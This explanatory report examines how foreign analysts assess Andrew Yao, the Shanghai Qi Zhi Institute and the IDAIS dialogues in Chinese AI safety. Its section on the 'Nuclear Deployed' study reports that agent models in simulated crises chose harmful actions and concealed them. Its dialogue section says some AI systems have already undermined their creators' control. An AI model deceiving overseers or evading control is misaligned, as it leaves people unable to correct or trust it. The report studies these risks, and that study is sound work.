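# How outside analysts assess Andrew Yao and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute in Chinese AI safety

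## Andrew Yao, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the people who assess them

The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (Qi Zhi for short) does research on artificial intelligence, cryptography, quantum computing and other parts of computer science. Its dean is Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. Yao is also one of the most prominent people in China to warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. The institute bears his given name; in Chinese he is Yao Qizhi.

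Analysts outside China study Yao because official documents leave them unsure how much Chinese scientists and the Chinese state worry about the extreme risks that Western researchers have debated for years. They write about him at length but usually give the institute only a line or two, and the shared name makes it easy to credit one with the other's work. Yao is the institute's dean, but he also holds several other posts, and a statement he signs as a scientist is not automatically the institute's work.

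### Yao's career

Yao, a native of Shanghai, earned his first degree in Taiwan, then doctorates in physics at Harvard and computer science at the University of Illinois. He taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, according to his Tsinghua University biography, *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*.

Yao made his reputation in theoretical computer science. In 1977 he published what is now called Yao's principle. To prove that no algorithm that makes random choices can be fast on every input, it is enough to find one random mix of inputs on which every algorithm without random choices is slow on average. Two years later he asked how many bits two people must exchange when each holds half of the data needed for an answer, which started the field of communication complexity. In 1982 he posed the "millionaires' problem" of how two rich people can find out which of them has more money without revealing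 how much they have. He showed that they can do it by exchanging encrypted messages that reveal only the comparison. He won the Turing Award in 2000.

Yao left Princeton for Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004. The next year he founded the "Yao Class" there, an undergraduate programme for a small, selected group of students. Tsinghua University's *Yao Class* credits the programme with a worldwide reputation for the best undergraduates and teaching, but this is the university's own assessment. Outsiders support a narrower claim, that its graduates matter to the Chinese AI industry. The South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad* put the peak value of start-ups by Yao's followers, including the AI firms Megvii and Pony.ai, at more than US$12 billion.

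Yao founded Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences in 2011 and is its dean. In 2019 he founded an AI programme, the "Zhi Class". He also chairs the academic committee of Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI, so his post closest to AI policy is at Tsinghua in Beijing.

Yao turned to AI risk late in his career. Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, dates his first public references to AI safety to around 2020 and finds them more frequent and more urgent from 2023. In October 2023 Yao joined fellow Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as an author of "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". The paper warned that AI could bring about the "marginalization or extinction of humanity" and called on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Soon afterwards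 Yao attended the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which Chinese and foreign scientists agree on joint statements. He was also a senior adviser to the 2024 international scientific report on AI safety, which the British government commissioned and Bengio led.

Most of Yao's recent research is on subjects other than extreme risks from AI. Of the ten recent papers on his Tsinghua page, only the one with Hinton and Bengio is about those risks. Six are about making language models better at reasoning or proving theorems. Another describes a system for privately screening orders of synthetic DNA, which is relevant to biological weapons and draws on the kind of cryptography that Yao began in 1982.

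### Frontier AI, loss of control and *anquan*

The warnings concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from AI. Such harm can come from deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to help make a pathogen, or from loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

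In a 2021 paper, Wen Gao, who directs a large Chinese AI laboratory and is a dean at Peking University, and several colleagues described one path to loss of control. As Sheehan summarises it, an AI system repeatedly improves itself until its abilities far exceed those of people. Gao and his colleagues thought the outcome would "inevitably be catastrophic" unless people took sufficient countermeasures first. Scientists disagree about how likely such an outcome is and how soon it might happen. Some policy specialists think the discussion distracts from harms that AI already causes.

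The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and a translator can tell which is meant only from context. "AI *anquan*" can refer to preventing loss of control, protecting a model from hackers, or keeping politically sensitive content off the internet. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where he cannot tell.

The difference matters most in official slogans. For years senior leaders of the Chinese Communist Party have called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". If the first word is translated as "safe", they are asking engineers to build systems that do not fail dangerously and that their operators can stop, which is close to what Yao asks for. If it is translated as "secure", they want China to have AI that foreign governments and suppliers cannot cut off or tamper with, and "controllable" means controllable by the state rather than by the operator. Sheehan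 judges from context that the leaders meant national security and sovereign control. On that reading, someone who saw only the English word "safe" would mistake the slogan for evidence of concern about dangerous machines.

Regulations raise the same problem. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes require companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations". Sheehan explains that these were meant to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights, though the term might suggest tests for dangerous abilities. Some official wording avoids the ambiguity. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control", a phrase whose meaning doesn't depend on the choice between "safety" and "security".

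### What Qi Zhi is and does

In its biography of Yao, Tsinghua University credits him with setting up four institutes between 2018 and 2020 for "AI-inspired fundamental research across disciplines". Qi Zhi is the one in Shanghai, and the others include institutes in Nanjing and Xi'an. The biography gives no separate founding date for Qi Zhi.

The city government counts the institute among its own projects. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's progress report for 2022, *2022上海科技进步报告*, lists eight high-level research institutions whose construction the city was speeding up. Qi Zhi comes first, though nothing in the report indicates that the order is a ranking. The list also includes Shanghai AI Lab, a much larger state-backed laboratory that builds AI models and studies their safety.

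In its report for 2025, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission places Qi Zhi among the city's "new-type research and development institutions", a Chinese science policy category that includes non-profit bodies, public institutions and companies. Neither the category nor the commission's entries on the institute show its legal form, and the entries name no funder or budget. It is reasonable to guess that the city provides money, because an earlier commission report describes long-term funding for new-type institutions that take on strategic tasks, but the passage does not identify Qi Zhi as a recipient. How much of the institute's income comes from the city, central government or companies remains an open question, which is important for anyone who wants to treat its activities as a sign of official intent.

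The 2025 entry lists privacy computing, autonomous driving, computer architecture and smart healthcare as Qi Zhi's research fields. It names Huawei, Tencent, China Telecom and the carmaker Li Auto as partners, and reports that a camera-based driver-assistance technology is widely used. Privacy computing, which lets organisations analyse their combined data without showing it to one another, grew directly out of Yao's millionaires' problem. China Daily (2025) adds quantum computing, reporting that Qi Zhi is one of 12 institutions in a joint Shanghai initiative on quantum AI.

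The 2025 entry does not mention AI safety. This is weak evidence, because the entry is only a few lines long and focuses on results that industry has adopted, so work on loss of control would be unlikely to appear in it. An unofficial copy of part of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute's home page, useful only as a lead, also has little on AI safety. It has notices of 2025 papers at conferences on robotics, cryptography, computer vision, machine learning and language processing, and news of a doctoral programme with Shanghai universities. One of its seven longer news items deals with loss of control, and reports that Hinton came to Shanghai in 2025, at Yao's invitation, for an IDAIS meeting and the World AI Conference (WAIC), a large annual gathering backed by the government.

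Neither document has enough information to calculate what share of Qi Zhi's work concerns AI safety. Counting the word *anquan* would not help. On the copied home page, it means safety in the Chinese name of IDAIS, but it is part of "information security" in the programme of a forum that Qi Zhi held at WAIC. Adding the two together would count cryptography as work on catastrophic risk. At most, this material supports describing Qi Zhi as a general computer science institute with strong cryptographers and roboticists, and a dean who cares a great deal about AI risk. The institute may do more safety research than these documents show.

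### The assessors

Much of the English-language writing on Yao and Qi Zhi comes from a few sources. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, publishes the report series *State of AI Safety in China*. Sheehan co-directs the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Carnegie takes no institutional positions, so the judgements in his article are his own. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is an American think tank that focuses more narrowly on AI. Newspapers publish profiles, interviews and conference reports.

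All of these are outside Qi Zhi, but some are much further removed from it than others. China Daily is owned by the Chinese state, and its account of a Shanghai research initiative is close to an official announcement. The South China Morning Post is a Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba, which develops AI models, bought in 2016. Concordia AI is independent of the institutions it covers but works with some of them, including Shanghai AI Lab. Carnegie and IAPS are further removed because they are based outside China and under no Chinese authority, though their analysts go to many of the same meetings as the people they write about.

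The International AI Safety Report succeeded a 2024 report that Yao advised. Its 2026 edition lists Yao, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Scott Singer of Carnegie among its contributors. People from two of the main organizations that assess Yao have therefore contributed to the same publication as he has. They may not have worked closely with him, because the advisers, writers and reviewers of such a report may never work together.

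Such ties give an assessor access to unpublished information. In August 2024, when the Chinese government had made no official statement about creating an AI safety institute (AISI), a government-backed body like those in Britain and the United States, Sheehan reported rumours that leading figures in Chinese AI were pressing for one and that the government was seriously considering it. The rumours were partly borne out in February 2025, when a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as the country's counterpart to an AISI. An analyst without contacts would have had to rely on published texts and translate *anquan* in each of them.

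An organisation that hopes to work with a laboratory again has a reason to describe it kindly. This is a reason to read Concordia AI's assessments carefully, but it isn't evidence that Concordia AI has ever softened a judgement. Selection bias is probably a more serious problem. The Chinese scientists whom foreign analysts meet at dialogues on AI risk chose to attend, so judging Chinese opinion by them will make concern look more common than it is.

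Assessors also draw on one another's work. *Profile Shanghai AI Lab driving both AI safety and development*, from MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, describes the laboratory as a leader in technical safety research and cites Concordia AI for this. It also cites publicly available safety benchmarks from the laboratory. Still, a reader who found the same judgement in both places might take it for two independent findings, when it is a single finding from Concordia AI, which works with the laboratory.

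Sheehan's article is limited in a different way because it does not mention Qi Zhi. It discusses Yao's career, his signatures and his 2024 WAIC speech, and calls him "perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China", but presents him throughout as a Tsinghua professor.

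## What surveys of Chinese AI safety organisations say about Qi Zhi

Between 2023 and 2025, analysts at Concordia AI, IAPS and Carnegie mapped the Chinese organisations that work on AI safety. Most of their surveys have rules about which institutions to include. Qi Zhi is missing from the two surveys of 2024, but two publications from 2025 list it as a founding member of CnAISDA and a co-host of its launch. In 2024 the analysts were looking for papers, tests and standards, whereas in 2025 they were looking at the membership of a new network.

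### Concordia AI's lists of research groups

Concordia AI's first *State of AI Safety in China*, published in October 2023, reported that at least thirteen notable Chinese labs had released preprints on AI safety in the previous year, though the summary does not name the labs.

The next edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) used much stricter criteria for listing a group. It considered papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 that had substantial contributions from Chinese authors and dealt with large models or AI models for science. It called the last two or three authors of each paper, who had probably guided the research, "anchor authors". It listed a group if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on three or more papers.

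Eleven groups qualified. Five from the 2023 list dropped out for lack of relevant papers, two at Tsinghua merged into one entry, and four new groups joined. Chinese researchers released nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month in the six months before the report, up from six a month in the seven months before that.

The report's text names ten of the eleven groups and does not mention Qi Zhi. Seven of the ten belong to universities in Beijing and Shanghai, and the other three to ByteDance, Microsoft Research Asia and Shanghai AI Lab. The eleventh is probably a language processing group at Tianjin University, whose safety tests the report describes. So Concordia AI, which follows Chinese safety research closely, did not credit Qi Zhi with any researcher who had guided three papers on the safety of large models in about a year.

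An institution can matter to AI safety in China without passing the three-paper test. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-funded lab, is not among the ten named groups either, although it held well-attended safety forums at its conferences and leading figures there have warned of extreme risks.

The survey's scope also put Qi Zhi at a disadvantage. Zhou, Ng and Tse separated the two meanings of *anquan* and left out much of AI security, including the protection of data and of model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. This would exclude much of Qi Zhi's work on cryptography and privacy computing. They also left out safety research on smaller models to keep their dataset clearly defined, and acknowledged that this excluded many relevant papers.

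Yao appears once in the 2024 report. The chapter on international governance names him as one of the scientists who convened IDAIS, along with Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua dean and former president of Baidu. The chapter on expert views also covers the meetings but names other signatories, such as Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, who leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). The report does not summarise Yao's opinions or connect him with Qi Zhi.

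Concordia AI announced the 2026 edition of the series in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, on 14 July 2026. The 2024 list is evidence about only one year of Qi Zhi's output, so it cannot show how much safety research the institute does now.

### IAPS's search for Chinese counterparts

In October 2024 China had no official AISI, so foreign institutes looking for a Chinese counterpart had to decide which organisations to approach. Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest wrote IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* to help them choose. They looked for institutions with government links that did at least some of the work of the British and American institutes. They divided that work into technical research (including tests of AI models), standards and cooperation.

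To qualify, an organisation that did such work only as a sideline needed more than one publication, project or other sign of engagement. University groups and companies were included only if they had unusually close ties to policymakers. This excluded many of the groups on Concordia AI's list, so the two surveys overlap less than their titles suggest.

Elmgren and Guest began with English-language writing on Chinese AI governance, including Concordia AI's publications and Sheehan's articles. They also used Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou to search in Chinese for "AI safety" together with words for testing, standards and international cooperation. They then searched Chinese government documents for the same terms.

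They recommended five institutions:

- CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, for evaluations of AI models
- Shanghai AI Lab, for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation
- TC260, a committee of the national standards body, for standards
- I-AIIG, for international cooperation
- BAAI, also for international cooperation

Qi Zhi has no entry in the survey and does not appear in its closing section on newer bodies, some of which seemed to be hoping for recognition as China's official AISI. The Shanghai body in that section is the Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory, which Shanghai AI Lab's governance centre and a municipal testing centre launched in July 2024 with the city's support. A footnote lists Yao as a member of I-AIIG's academic committee, an author of the paper on extreme risks and one of two Chinese conveners of IDAIS.

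Qi Zhi might well have met the requirement for government links, since Shanghai counts it among the city's own projects, but the requirement for safety work was harder to meet. A search for "AI safety" would find the institute only if documents about it used the phrase, and even the city's short 2025 entry on Qi Zhi doesn't. Elmgren and Guest took some of their leads from Concordia AI, so they were also less likely to notice an institute that Concordia AI had left out. The two 2024 surveys are therefore not fully independent evidence that Qi Zhi did little on AI safety.

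Four months later, Qi Zhi took part in the kind of international work that IAPS had been looking for.

### The launch of CnAISDA

Eight Chinese institutions announced CnAISDA in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter issue from April 2025, sorts them into three types:

- Universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
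- State-backed labs: BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and Qi Zhi
- Government-affiliated think tanks: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), published in June, is the fullest study of the network. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. The interviews make it the best placed of the surveys to cover work that was never published online. Two of the three researchers had also written the IAPS survey, so the analysts overlap here too.

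Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions, including those with other countries' AISIs. Its website was only in English. It also advised the government, but it showed few signs of testing models itself. CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI all had experience with such tests, but as separate institutions. The British institute had started with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, whereas CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own.

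CnAISDA's relationship with the state was also unclear. Fu Ying wrote that the network had been "established with government support", and Singer and colleagues found the leaders' claims of official backing credible but could not tell which part of the government had given it. The network's English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in Chinese.

Tsinghua was at the centre of the network. CnAISDA listed an address and telephone number at the university, and three of the four people the study profiles as its builders, Yao, Xue and Fu, were also there. The fourth, Zeng Yi, works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

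Singer and colleagues describe one clear role for Qi Zhi, co-hosting the Paris launch with I-AIIG. Their table of members describes it only as a research group led by Yao. Their profile of Yao covers his two organisations at Tsinghua, his part in IDAIS and his 2024 WAIC speech, but does not mention Qi Zhi. They spend three paragraphs on CCID, asking why an industrial development body with little connection to AI had joined. They do not ask the same about Qi Zhi, although a general computer science institute with little visible safety work is also a slightly odd choice.

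Yao is dean of Qi Zhi and chairs I-AIIG's academic committee. In his keynote speech at the launch, he spoke about the growth of technical safety teams in China. Concordia AI introduces him there as a Tsinghua professor, even though Qi Zhi hosted the event.

Co-hosting can mean anything from running the programme to lending a name, and neither Concordia AI nor Carnegie reports who organised the event, paid for it or chose the speakers. The launch is good evidence that Qi Zhi publicly supported the network, but weaker evidence that the institute helped to design it. The document presented that day, which called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks", was CnAISDA's, not Qi Zhi's.

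The two descriptions of Qi Zhi also suggest different reasons for its membership. "State-backed lab" may lead readers to see the institute's presence as a sign of official intent, while "research group led by Yao" makes it look like an extension of one scientist's work. Shanghai's lists of its research institutions support Concordia AI's "state-backed" label, though the newsletter names no funder. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a city can support an institute that belongs to a safety network because of its dean.

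CnAISDA's later activity is consistent with a role that mainly involves convening people. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at WAIC, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. The head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Qi Zhi beside Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI

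Concordia AI's newsletter puts Qi Zhi in the same category as Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI, but analysts know far more about the other two. IAPS gave Shanghai AI Lab about ten pages and BAAI about five. The table compares what the surveys report about the three. The details on the two larger labs date from October 2024, and those on Qi Zhi from 2025.

| | Shanghai AI Lab | BAAI | Qi Zhi |
|---|---|---|---|
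| Funders named | Shanghai city government | Beijing city government and the science ministry | None |
| Safety tests and research | Several public sets of safety tests, including one on biological, chemical and cyber harm | A testing platform with a section on "safety and values" | Contributors to a paper on dangerous decisions by AI agents |
| Standards | Leads a working group on safety evaluation | Contributed to at least three national AI standards | None reported |
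| Meetings | Seminars and a safety contest in China | Annual conference with a safety forum; co-hosted an IDAIS meeting | Co-hosted the launch of CnAISDA |

The surveys describe Shanghai AI Lab in more detail, mainly because it has published more that outsiders can inspect. One of its test sets, SALAD-Bench, has more than 200 questions on dangers such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Another, FLAMES, checks whether a model's answers in Chinese fit five groups of values, including fairness, safety and traditional values such as harmony and courtesy. Outside researchers can read the questions and decide which concern catastrophic risk.

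An organisation can have a long entry without doing much work on such risks. BAAI's platform, FlagEval, tests whether a model will help with crimes or cyberattacks, but also whether it slanders the Communist Party or damages the country's image. IAPS found no test in it of whether a model could escape human control. BAAI's conferences and its senior figures' public statements are better evidence of concern about that risk than its tests are.

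The paper in Qi Zhi's column, "Nuclear Deployed" from March 2025, is about catastrophic risk. The researchers placed 12 leading language models as autonomous agents in simulated crises such as wars and pandemics. According to Concordia AI, many of the models chose harmful actions without malicious instructions in the 14,400 simulations, and then tried to cover them up. Models that were better at reasoning were often more dangerous and more deceptive.

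The paper also shows how easily a survey could miss Qi Zhi's research. One of the paper's anchor authors, Xu Wei, is vice dean of the institute that Yao heads at Tsinghua, and other contributors come from Qi Zhi. If Concordia AI applied its 2024 rule and listed Xu under his Tsinghua post, the paper would count towards a Tsinghua group. Qi Zhi could therefore stay off the list even if its researchers contributed to a dozen such papers. Counting the paper in full for both institutions would be just as misleading, because one piece of research would look like two.

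The surveys also differ in where they place Yao himself. IAPS mentions him in a footnote on I-AIIG, and Carnegie profiles him as a Tsinghua figure. Only the newsletter's note on the paper mentions that he leads both the Tsinghua institute and Qi Zhi. None of these descriptions is wrong, but a reader who consulted only one survey would get an idea of where his safety work takes place that depended on which one they chose.

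Lists of members and papers are also poor guides to influence. Fu Ying's name is not on CnAISDA's website, yet she announced the network's purpose in Paris and in a newspaper article, and Singer and colleagues call her its "clear public champion". They could identify her role because she spoke publicly, but someone who persuaded officials in private would be much harder to find. There was plenty of opportunity to do so in the months before the launch, when rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai were apparently competing to become China's AISI. Singer and colleagues report nothing about what Qi Zhi did in that period.

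Papers usually list every author's affiliations, so analysts could count all the safety papers with a Qi Zhi author and divide the credit among the institutions involved. But to find out whether anyone in government listens to Qi Zhi, as distinct from Yao, they would need to interview the officials who deal with the institute.

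## The scientists' dialogues and how they were reported

Foreign readers are most likely to have seen Yao's name in news about the International Dialogues on AI Safety. He convened the first meeting in October 2023 with Bengio, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, and by April 2026 he had signed five joint statements. Qi Zhi had a much smaller part. It was a partner in the July 2025 Shanghai meeting, and one of its researchers signed the 2024 Venice statement.

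Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk run the series through the Safe AI Forum, which they founded after the first meeting. FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, housed the forum until late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum says it takes no money from corporate AI labs. That fits the advice in IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* that organisers should seek non-partisan funders, so that neither China nor the United States suspects the meetings of bias.

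| Meeting | Hosts | Main demand | Qi Zhi's known part, apart from Yao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | The four conveners, with FAR.AI | Registration and outside audits of advanced models | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, BAAI | Red lines that no AI system may cross | None |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | National safety authorities and plans for emergencies | One signatory |
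| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Qi Zhi, Shanghai AI Lab | Safety assurance from developers and red lines that others can verify | Partner |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks | None |

### What the scientists asked for

At Oxford the signatories recommended that governments define "clear red lines" and require the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed one, along with all its copies. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Beijing the group proposed specific red lines, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, deceive its creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks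 on its own.

In Venice the scientists discussed what governments would do if an AI system crossed a red line. They wanted each country to have an authority that registers the AI systems within its borders, and an international body to coordinate these authorities. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who took part, asked "who are you going to call?" in such an emergency and said that no plan existed.

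The scientists at the Shanghai meeting wrote that some existing AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future, and Concordia AI took the change as a sign of greater urgency. The signatories asked for tests and monitoring before and after a model's release, and for research on systems that are safe by design.

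The London statement is mostly about misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from the institute for AI industry research that Zhang founded, includes both the English text and the official Chinese translation. The signatories predicted that people with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. The statement mentions loss of control only briefly, as one of the later risks for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. Governments already want to keep such weapons away from terrorists, so signing this statement is weaker evidence of concern about loss of control than signing the Beijing or Shanghai ones.

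Some of the London demands could be costly for Chinese companies, however. The group wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests and a delayed release, and to write them into a legal compact. They thought delays were especially important for open-weight models, which developers can't recall once people have downloaded them. Alibaba and other Chinese companies release many of their models as open weights. The group also demanded mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which is close to Yao's research, since he helped design a system for screening DNA orders privately.

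The London text describes the stakes as trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English, but as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. The mismatch is probably a translation error, because Chinese groups large numbers differently from English. Anyone who wants to know exactly what Yao signed should still check both versions.

### Qi Zhi's part in the meetings

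The organisers' list of signatories for the earlier meetings gives Yao's post at Qi Zhi before his Tsinghua posts. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), from Tsinghua IIIS, the Beijing institute he heads, calls him dean of IIIS and of the university's College of Artificial Intelligence, and does not mention Qi Zhi. Tsinghua AIR does not mention Qi Zhi either. A university has an obvious reason to list its own titles, so the omission is little evidence about Yao's relationship with the Shanghai institute. But neither account suggests that Qi Zhi had a role in London.

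A signatory's listed affiliation is poor evidence of the institution's position. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, lists Yao as a Tsinghua professor, with a note that affiliations "do not imply institutional endorsement". The same caution makes sense for He Tianxing, the researcher who signed in Venice. He leads a research group at Qi Zhi and is an assistant professor in Yao's institute at Tsinghua, so his signature could represent either institution or neither.

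The Shanghai meeting differed from the others because Qi Zhi itself was a partner. The Safe AI Forum tends to work with an organisation near the meeting, such as BAAI for Beijing or the University of Oxford for London, and the Venice meeting was held in a building owned by the founder of the Berggruen Institute. Qi Zhi was a natural choice for Shanghai, since it was local and Yao was its dean. As with the CnAISDA launch, the organisers do not report who paid for the meeting, set the agenda or drafted the statement. The forum can also reach Yao without Qi Zhi, as it did in March 2026, when Heide took a delegation to Tsinghua's College of Artificial Intelligence and they discussed AI safety with him.

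### Press reports and the question of official approval

The strongest claim about official approval came after the Beijing meeting. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* called the presence of Chinese officials "a signal of tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". It gave no other evidence of endorsement and named no official or ministry. Bengio was the only participant it quoted on the discussions. It described Yao as one of China's most prominent computer scientists and did not mention Qi Zhi.

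FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), gives a fuller account of what the officials did. The scientists settled the statement on the first day and presented it on the second to senior officials and chief executives, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". FAR.AI was describing its own event and did not name the officials either. Its account supports half of the newspaper's claim. Someone in government probably approved of the forum, since senior officials would be unlikely to join a foreign-run meeting in Beijing without permission. But hearing the red lines presented did not commit the government to them, and endorsement of the "outcomes" would need better evidence, such as an official document that repeated them.

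Other outlets spread the story without adding much to it. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* describes the signatories almost exactly as the Financial Times does.

The New York Times was more careful about Venice. Tobin (2024) wrote in *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against ‘Catastrophic Risks’* that the group had briefed senior Chinese officials at the Beijing meeting, and that some of the Chinese institutions involved received state funding and advised the government. She did not suggest that the government had approved the statement. She also quoted people outside the group. Sheehan said that each country feared the other would race ahead if it slowed down for safety, and Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute thought collaboration was crucial. The participants she quoted were Hadfield and Bengio. She described Yao as the teacher of a course whose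 students founded many of China's top technology companies, and did not mention Qi Zhi, although one of its researchers had signed the statement.

Other coverage of the Venice meeting was less precise. Fortune (2024) reported that the scientists thought catastrophe could come "any day", whereas Tobin reported their warning that AI could overtake its makers within years. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compared the dialogues to the Cold War meetings of scientists that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The Berggruen Institute publishes Noema and co-hosted the Venice meeting, so this flattering comparison did not come from an independent source. The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, but Noema mistakenly placed it at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI summit that week.

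Hinton drew most of the attention in Shanghai. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* mentioned near the end that he had signed the dialogue's statement with more than 20 other experts. The Chinese technology site TMTPost said much the same, then reported that Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, had received Hinton on 24 July.

The meeting with Chen is better evidence of access to power than anything in the reports on Beijing, because the official's name and rank are known. Chen sits on the 24-member Politburo, and Yao attended the meeting, according to Concordia AI. But the city presented the visitors as guests of WAIC. In the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development and encouraged the experts to work together through the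 conference. Concordia AI thought it likely that Hinton had raised loss of control with officials that week, but noted that the official summaries did not record which risks they had discussed. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, took part in the dialogue and signed the statement, so the organization was not a detached observer. Its report does not mention Qi Zhi.

The London dialogue seems to have attracted little independent reporting. The fullest accounts come from the two Tsinghua institutes, and neither mentions a meeting with Chinese officials.

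### How much weight a signature can bear

A signature is good evidence of what a person is willing to say in public alongside foreign colleagues, which matters in China because scientists take a risk when they sign something the government dislikes. Signatures are much weaker evidence of how many others agree, because the organisers chose whom to invite and the same people tend to return. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counted 24 signatories in Beijing, 13 of them from Chinese institutions and companies. Across the first three meetings, only 17 people from Chinese organisations signed any statement, and four of them, including Yao, signed all three.

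Signing a statement also doesn't show that the signer will act on it. Zhang Peng, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024. Two months later, Zhipu made safety commitments alongside other companies at an international summit in Seoul. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) found that none of the Chinese companies that signed those commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

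*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three scientists, offers a good reason to doubt the common suspicion that Chinese scientists voice concern about AI risks to reassure foreigners. Most of the remarks it collects were in Chinese, in speeches to Chinese audiences or on Chinese websites, and no one promoted them abroad. This argument is less helpful for the dialogues, whose statements come out in English and Chinese and whose purpose is partly diplomatic. Yao's remarks to Chinese audiences are therefore a useful check on the joint statements he signs.

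### Yao's warnings and Chinese optimism

In his 2024 WAIC speech, Yao described AI as a "new species". At the same conference a year later, he gave an interview to Yicai, a Shanghai financial news outlet. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reported his view that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, was arriving faster than expected. Yao, who made his name by proving what algorithms can and cannot do, said that safety was all the more important because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design.

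The rest of the interview is milder than the statement Yao had just signed. He attributed the fear that people could lose control of AI to "several experts". He said people everywhere could enjoy a better life if safety governance was done well, and praised Shanghai as a place to do it. Jin does not mention Qi Zhi, though the institute would have been a relevant example. The article wrongly dates the dialogue's statement to WAIC, which began the day after the dialogue ended. It also wrongly calls the statement the first global call to keep AI under human control, overlooking the three earlier statements.

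Seven months later, The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) did not mention Yao, and a reader could have concluded that people like him hardly existed. Vivian Wang reported that in a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, against 35 percent of Americans. She suggested several reasons, including useful and mostly free products, national pride and a government that promotes AI heavily. She also thought officials might be silencing pessimists, and gave the example of censored posts about crashes involving self-driving cars. The Star reprinted Wang's article as *The East-West AI divide* (2026).

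Wang's findings and Yao's warnings are compatible. She wrote mainly about the public and about jobs, films, deepfakes and children's toys, whereas the dialogues bring together a few dozen specialists to discuss catastrophe. The survey question also obscures differences of opinion. Someone who believes, as Yao told Yicai, that AI will do great good if governments manage its dangers could truthfully answer that the benefits outweigh the risks. "Optimism" may also be the wrong word. A journalist who spent weeks interviewing people in China told Zershaaneh Qureshi that she had found pragmatism, among people who assumed the technology was coming whatever they thought of it.

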